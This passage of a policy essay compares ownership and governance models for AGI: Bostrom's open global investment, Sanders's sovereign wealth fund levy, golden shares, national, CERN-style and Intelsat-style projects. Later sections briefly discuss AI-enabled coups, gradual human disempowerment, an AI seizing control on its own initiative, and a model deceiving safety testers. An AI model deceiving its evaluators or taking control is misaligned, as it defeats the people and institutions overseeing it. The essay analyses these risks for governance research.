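Under the bill, no payout may require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends. The companies would need to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends, because half would go to private shareholders. All the companies in the S&P 500 paid about $630 billion in 2024, and many AI companies are still losing money. The fund's directors might have to choose between the payments Sanders has promised and the safety research they are supposed to encourage.

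Sanders's Senate office argues in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would pay nothing for the shares, but voters who had come to expect $1,000 a year would notice if that amount fell. If a safety order reduced the fund's value by a tenth, each American would lose about $100 a year. LessWrong readers worried that safety advocates who invested in AI companies would become reluctant to criticise them, and a national fund would give every voter the same conflict of interest.

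### Tax, restitution or expropriation

The rate in Sanders's bill is well below 100 per cent, but the levy still looks like one of the special punitive taxes that Bostrom wants the host government to renounce. It singles out one industry and applies to companies built under different rules, and the bill's findings include the claim that a few "oligarchs" have "essentially stolen" other people's creative work. The levy also takes half the votes and provides no compensation. It is uncertain whether courts would treat the transfer as a taking, but investors would have good reason to regard it as expropriation.

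Sanders would answer that AI companies owe the public for the books, art, code and conversations their models learned from. On that view, the levy is restitution, and no more a punishment than Alaska's charge to oil companies for the state's oil. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025 and $3,284 in 2022. The comparison is imperfect because Alaska plainly owns the oil under its land, while courts are still deciding what AI companies owe the authors of their training data.

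Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* quotes Sanders as saying that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and that "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity". If that argument is right, it supports sharing the wealth more widely than the bill would. The fund would pay only Americans, but people elsewhere, such as a Nigerian novelist or an Indian programmer, helped to train the models too.

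If Americans owned half of a company in equal shares and shareholders around the world owned the rest, its Gini coefficient on Bostrom's measure would be at most 0.934, the average of 0.958 for full nationalisation and 0.91 for ownership by shareholders alone. Ownership would be more equal worldwide than under full nationalisation, but probably a little less equal than if the shares were left alone. Within the United States, the bill would reduce inequality considerably.

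TAG24 gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. It also mentioned Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal for a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs to the technology. Such a levy could fit OGI more easily, as long as the rate was moderate and the rules applied to every developer, because the government would take money rather than control.

### Buying the shares instead

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders holds up as an example, owns no more than 10 per cent of any public company, as TAG24 notes. It invests abroad and buys its shares at the market price, as Bostrom hopes governments will do under OGI. He cites proposals for public AI funds, including some that would borrow the money, and would ideally like a fund under the United Nations to own some of the shares.

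A government could insure its citizens against losing their jobs to AI by borrowing to buy shares in AI companies. In the earlier example, investors valued AGI Corp at $1.45 trillion because it had a 10 per cent chance of being worth $10 trillion and would otherwise be worth $0.5 trillion. A government that borrowed $145 billion to buy a tenth of the company would own shares worth $1 trillion if AGI arrived, when many of its citizens might need support. If AGI did not arrive, the shares would be worth $50 billion and the government would have lost $95 billion, but most people would still have their jobs and could pay the tax to cover the loss.

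Rich countries can borrow to buy shares more easily than poor ones, which pay much higher interest and have more urgent uses for the money. Buying shares gives a government less influence than it might expect. In November 2025 Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owned about 1 per cent of Tesla, voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but more than 75 per cent of the votes cast were in favour.

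### Golden shares and soft nationalisation

A government can get control of a company without a large stake by holding a golden share, which lets its holder veto particular decisions. Bostrom describes the golden share as the extreme case of shares with unequal votes. He says that a government's golden share can amount to soft nationalisation, in which case the company fits OGI less well than if investors had bought all their rights on commercial terms.

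The United States acquired a golden share in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel. Trump made it a condition of approving the deal. The government can veto, among other things, decisions to move the headquarters from Pittsburgh, send production or jobs abroad, or cut the investment Nippon had promised. While Trump is president, the company's charter gives these rights to him by name. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after officials told it they would use the veto.

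Governments have often used golden shares to keep foreigners from gaining control, which is nearly the opposite of OGI's purpose. Britain still has one in the defence company BAE Systems, whose rules stop any foreign shareholder from controlling more than 15 per cent of the votes. Bostrom would allow a single country 20 per cent of AGI Corp.

A golden share could also let a government stop a dangerous AI model without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The company would agree in advance to let the government halt the training or release of a model, and investors would know this when they bought their shares. But a shareholder, unlike a regulator, normally doesn't have to give reasons for its vote or hold a hearing. Anthropic won its California case partly because the Pentagon had denied it proper notice and a hearing. It might not have been able to make that argument if the Pentagon had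 been a shareholder using a veto Anthropic had granted.

The charter could limit the veto to safety, require written reasons and let an independent arbitrator review them. Without these limits, a president could refuse to approve a model until the company changed its political views or moved a factory to a friendly state. The veto would bind only the company that issued the share, so a government would need a share from each AI developer. Otherwise, a careless company could carry on while the others waited.

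## Comparison with government and international projects

A government that wants more control than a golden share provides could build AGI itself, alone or with other states. In an appendix, Bostrom compares OGI with three projects of this kind. He calls his remarks brief and tentative. Each of the three has a stronger case than the one he presents.

### A national project

At its best, a "Manhattan project for AGI" would be open and lawful. Congress would approve its funding, and voters could remove the president who ran it. The government would merge the country's AI laboratories, so the project would have no domestic competitor and could pause for months after a bad test result. Intelligence agencies would guard the model weights, and nobody would get rich by releasing a system early.

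The original Manhattan Project was fast, with the US Army taking charge in 1942 and testing a bomb in July 1945. In its most expensive year the project cost about 0.4 per cent of American output, a share that would be roughly $120 billion today. Anthropic alone has committed more than seven times as much to purchases and leases. A national AGI project would have to raise money on this scale from taxpayers or take over what investors have already paid for, whereas investors bear the cost under OGI.

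The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept information from the American public more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed designs from the Los Alamos laboratory to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied an American one.

The Manhattan Project was also hard to stop. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, but the work continued. In July 1945 about 70 scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on published terms, but it probably never reached him. An open project with an independent regulator might do better, but a government that believes it is in a race has strong reasons for secrecy.

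### A laboratory run by many states

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954, and it now has 25 members. They pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. A "CERN for AGI" organized this way would belong to no single country, and Bostrom concedes that it could be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to the great powers.

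An AGI laboratory could not safely copy CERN's openness, because publishing model weights would also give them to criminals and hostile states. The laboratory would have to keep secrets while employing people from around the world, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. Bostrom thinks this would be daunting even for a group of allies.

He also doubts that a joint laboratory could keep up with a company. CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, circulated its first beam in 2008, 14 years after CERN's council approved it. Anthropic's spending commitments are several hundred times CERN's annual budget. A rival state could also lose its place in a joint laboratory in a crisis, much as it could lose the use of its shares. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

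A joint laboratory would not by itself stop anyone else from building AGI. Governments would also have to ban their own companies and national projects from competing with it. Bostrom argues that if they were ever willing to do this, they might do it for an OGI company too. He admits that they might impose such a ban more readily for a joint laboratory than for an American company, even one they could invest in. That seems likely, especially for China, and it is one of the best reasons to prefer the laboratory.

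### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat's satellite network had a commercial side that CERN lacks. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, presents Intelsat as a neglected precedent. AGI, like satellite communications, would probably have mainly commercial uses but also matter a great deal to national security.

The United States could have built the satellite network alone. COMSAT, the company that Congress authorised in 1962, had ordered its first satellite before any international agreement existed. But the American government wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the contest for world opinion, so the network had to serve poor countries too. AT&T, left to itself, would probably have built a system for rich countries, using satellites that needed expensive ground stations.

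In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Members invested in the system, paid to use it and earned a return on their investment. They also had free access to its inventions and technical data. Votes depended on use, which the negotiators first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60 per cent of the votes. New members could receive at most 17 per cent between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

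The United States could therefore block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If members still disagreed about a budget, a contract or a launch after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could only delay such a decision. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

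Intelsat's permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also set up what Bostrom calls a two-tier system. Every country had one vote in an Assembly of Parties, while a Board of Governors, with seats based on members' shares, supervised daily management. A Meeting of Signatories represented the organisations that had invested.

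Intelsat never had a global monopoly. The Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it stayed small. From the 1970s Intelsat also had to compete with national and regional satellites, and later with optical cables, so it cut its prices. Its rules did not let it charge more in places without competition, which helped poor countries but gave rich ones less reason to support it. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001, and from 2013 to 2020 it was a publicly traded company, the kind that Bostrom would start with.

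### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that a country with a commanding lead may choose to share control of an important technology if sharing brings it legitimacy and willing partners. Weighted votes can protect the leader while giving its allies real influence. A small group can agree quickly if it leaves the hardest questions for later.

They acknowledge that AGI has far greater military uses, so the United States would probably share less. The United States also depends more on its allies than it did in the 1960s, because TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that TSMC needs. Allies could use this dependence to get better terms, but negotiations might take longer. Europe settled quickly in 1964 partly because it could not build a rival system.

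In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill drafted a treaty for an international AGI project modelled on Intelsat. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work, and members would ban very large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. Countries that stayed out but obeyed the ban would receive some of the equity, limited access to the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty.

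The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be for countries that kept to the rules. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but only countries would vote.

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The United States, or any four of the nine founders, could therefore block a release. OGI has no check on release this strong. MacAskill's list of major decisions does not include continued training, although members would have to agree on a safety policy for it by a two-thirds vote.

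The draft also leaves a gap that could give the United States two-thirds of the vote by itself. If companies and individuals bought the entire 23 per cent, and their shares did not count towards the total vote, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5 per cent. Only the need for the founders' separate consent would then restrain it.

| | OGI | National project | CERN for AGI | Intelsat for AGI |
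|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Investors | Taxpayers | Member states | States, companies and other investors |
| Speed of starting | Immediate, since the companies exist | Quick in a crisis, if Congress agrees | Slow | Two years in the original case |
| Secrecy | Harder for listed companies, which must disclose risks | Strongest, including against voters | Hardest, with staff from many countries | Hard, but easier with few members |
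| Claim to legitimacy | Property law and regulation | Elections in one country | Equal votes for member states | A treaty with weighted votes |
| Who is left out | People without savings | Everyone outside the host country | Non-members | Most countries, from major decisions |
| Who can stop a release | The company or the host government | The host government | The council | The United States or any four founders |

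MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible arrangement. His main doubts are that its form is unfamiliar, that its bureaucracy might make bad decisions, and that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

### The case for putting a government in charge

*AGI and World Government*, another Forethought note by MacAskill and Hadshar, makes the most direct argument against leaving AGI to a company. It starts from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that the first project to build AGI soon has more power than any state. Unless other countries act fast, whoever governs that project would decide whom the AI obeys. If the project were a company, rules written for a business would become the constitution of a world government.

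Corporate governance was never designed or tested for political power. If the AI obeyed the chief executive, the result would probably be a dictatorship. If it obeyed the company's formal governance, the chief executive might outwit the directors, conspire with them and the largest shareholders, or start ignoring them.

A chief executive normally accepts dismissal because the staff, the banks and ultimately the police will side with the board. A chief executive with an AI that could replace the staff and defend the data centres could ignore the board's vote or a regulator's order. Even without such an AI, OpenAI's chief executive returned within a week of his dismissal in 2023, with the support of employees and a large investor.

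Even if the board stayed in control, power would rest with the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small part of society. Democratic government is the best method yet tried for controlling political power, and it has a far better claim to people's obedience than a company does. MacAskill and Hadshar add that a government would step in anyway once a company became powerful enough. They prefer a planned multinational project to one that a single government sets up in haste.

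They do not claim that this settles the matter, and the argument supports a joint project more strongly than a purely American one, because if one government in a coalition became authoritarian, the others could resist it. The number of people represented matters less to them beyond a certain point. Going from one ruler to an electorate of 100 million multiplies that number by 100 million, while going from several hundred million to the whole world multiplies it by only ten or twenty.

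Bostrom argues that government officials, like companies, could abuse AGI. When a LessWrong reader asked what would stop a company from taking over the world, he replied that a government laboratory might attempt the same and would face one fewer veto. He warns in his paper that AGI could make coups easier by automating intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and the armed forces. Past coups needed soldiers, who could refuse orders, whereas an automated army might not refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners lost power within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building.

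Bostrom's argument seems stronger for the early stages. A company begins without an army, and its government can watch it and take it over by force. For this reason, MacAskill and Hadshar themselves think a private company is less likely to become a world government than a national or international project is. Officials who abused a national project would face no stronger force at home.

But OGI would weaken the host government's power over the company, which is what makes the company safer. A government that had renounced nationalisation and let the company put its data centres abroad would find it harder to remove a chief executive who was preparing to seize power. OGI would need an exception for this case, such as letting a court appoint an administrator.

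If the company's AI became able to defeat the state, the government could still forbid a dangerous plan but could not enforce its decision. This second veto is therefore useful only before that point. A coalition that actually divided control of the data centres and weights among its members would be safer than either a company or a single government, but much harder to create.

Whoever owned the project, developers could take the precaution of training AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, and outsiders could check that they had done so. MacAskill's draft treaty would let members vote on rules for how the AI must behave, and he wants those rules to forbid loyalty to any single person or country. A host government could require the same of AGI Corp.

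### When states no longer need people

People could also lose their influence without a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on them. About 60 per cent of American output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so businesses mostly produce what people want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders.

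AI could gradually remove this dependence. Companies that replaced their workers with AI would outcompete those that did not, and wages would fall. Governments would get their revenue from taxes on AI companies and have less reason to keep people educated, healthy or content. Automated police would not side with protesters, as human officers might.

Attempts to fix one part could weaken another. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if each AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

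The closest precedent is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxing its people's work. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil money on their citizens while giving them little political power. These countries are better evidence that people in a rentier state lose influence than that they become poor.

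Even the link between oil and political power is uncertain. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tended to make countries less democratic, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, reported no such effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But every oil state has needed human soldiers and officials, so the precedent may understate how much AI could affect political power.

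*How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect elections to continue, but worry that politicians will rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws, until a change of government makes little practical difference. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because voters who saw their jobs disappearing might restrict AI while they still had the influence to do so.

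OGI would give some people an income that came from neither wages nor the state, which would make it easier for them to oppose the government. But the poorer half of American households own only about 1 per cent of the country's shares. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's observation that owning capital does not preserve power when an economy changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats, for example, began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. An investor who spread her money across every AI company would be less likely to fall behind in wealth, but her shares might carry few votes, and AI systems might make most of the companies' decisions.

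A nationalised project would be worse in one respect, because the state would own its main source of income outright, as many oil states do. An international project would divide that income among several governments. None of these arrangements would make states depend on people again. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the problem.

### Would the owners give way?

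Bostrom responds to such long-term worries by saying that OGI is meant only for the transition, and that superintelligent advisers may then help people design something better. But the owners would have to accept the change.

A government that ended AGI Corp's special position after ten years would take away most of what the company's shareholders had paid for. If a company's dividends grow by 5 per cent a year and investors want a return of 8 per cent, about three-quarters of the share price comes from dividends more than ten years away ((1.05 ÷ 1.08)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). The shareholders could also quote the government's own promises against it.

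Dominant owners do sometimes give up some control. The United States let its share of Intelsat's votes fall from a majority to 40 per cent, but it had agreed at the start to renegotiate. It also expected its technological lead to shrink, and it cared most about the early decisions. AGI Corp would have no such agreement with its partners, and its lead might grow. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the United States would be less willing to repeat the Intelsat bargain if it expected to become more dominant. MacAskill's draft treaty therefore requires members to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

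Threats can also work. In 1911 the House of Lords gave up its power to block most British laws after the government threatened to create hundreds of new peers to outvote the existing ones. Unlike the Lords, the owners of a company with superintelligent AI might be able to resist the state.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. By that standard, a decade of shareholder control would be tolerable as long as somebody could end it. The host government could write an end date and a buyout formula into AGI Corp's licence before anyone bought shares. Investors would pay less for the shares, but could not later accuse the government of breaking its word.

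### An AI that takes control itself

All these arrangements address which people should control the AI, on the assumption that people do control it. Bostrom accepts that none of them has a special remedy for an AI that tries to take over on its own initiative. A veto helps only if the people who hold it recognise the danger.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains why advanced AI may be difficult to govern under any owner. Theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Rost tests six requirements, including accountability and the power to correct mistakes, on an imagined superintelligent authority with a limited role, and finds that four fail. Safeguards that normally work separately also begin to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to understand what the AI is doing.

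If a board, a regulator and a treaty council all relied on the same safety tests, a model that deceived the testers would deceive all three.

The models differ in how much time they leave for safety research. A single project with a long lead could stop for a while, and MacAskill thinks even a few months could be very valuable. But this advantage comes from having few competitors, whether shareholders or states own the project.

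### Stopping altogether

Some people think nobody should build such a system, at least until someone has shown it is safe. According to Rost, more than 133,000 people have signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for international action on superintelligence, and Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium in early 2026.

A LessWrong reader told Bostrom that the only safe AGI is no AGI, and that most of humanity had not consented to the risk. Bostrom replied that the reader and his family would probably live longer if someone developed AGI, because an aligned AGI could extend life enormously. He also thought AI was more likely to be aligned than to be shut down.

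Suppose a person has 40 years to live without AGI. If AGI arrives in five years, she either dies at once or, if it is aligned, lives for another 1,000 years. If the chance of alignment is p, her expected remaining life with AGI is 5 + 1,000p years, which is more than 40 whenever p is above 3.5 per cent. This is what Bostrom means when he says that even quite a small chance could be enough.

The reader answered that he would refuse the bet even at 99 to 1 odds. The calculation counts one person's years but omits the permanent end of humanity and everyone who might have lived later. It also lets a few people gamble with the lives of others who never agreed. Bostrom had said he was speaking only from a "mundane perspective" that leaves out much of what matters, so the two were partly answering different questions.

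The calculation also compares AGI now with no AGI ever, but the reader wanted development to stop only until it was safe. Someone with a 95 per cent chance of surviving another decade should prefer to wait ten years if the delay would raise the chance of alignment from 50 per cent to more than about 53 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.95). If their chance of surviving the decade were only 50 per cent, they would gain nothing by waiting, even if the delay made alignment certain. So for most younger people, Bostrom's reasoning supports a delay that makes AGI even slightly safer, though it doesn't show that governments could achieve one.

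The reader thought they could. He said that more than 50 British lawmakers supported the campaign group ControlAI, and that regulation had progressed faster than alignment. He asked Bostrom to agree that people should halt AGI until it was safe, if that were possible. Bostrom left that larger question for another time.

MacAskill's treaty comes closest, of the arrangements compared here, to providing a way to halt. Its members would already have banned very large training runs that the project had not approved, so to stop they would only have to withhold approval and suspend their own runs. Under OGI, a host government could halt the companies on its own territory but would still have to persuade other countries to stop theirs.
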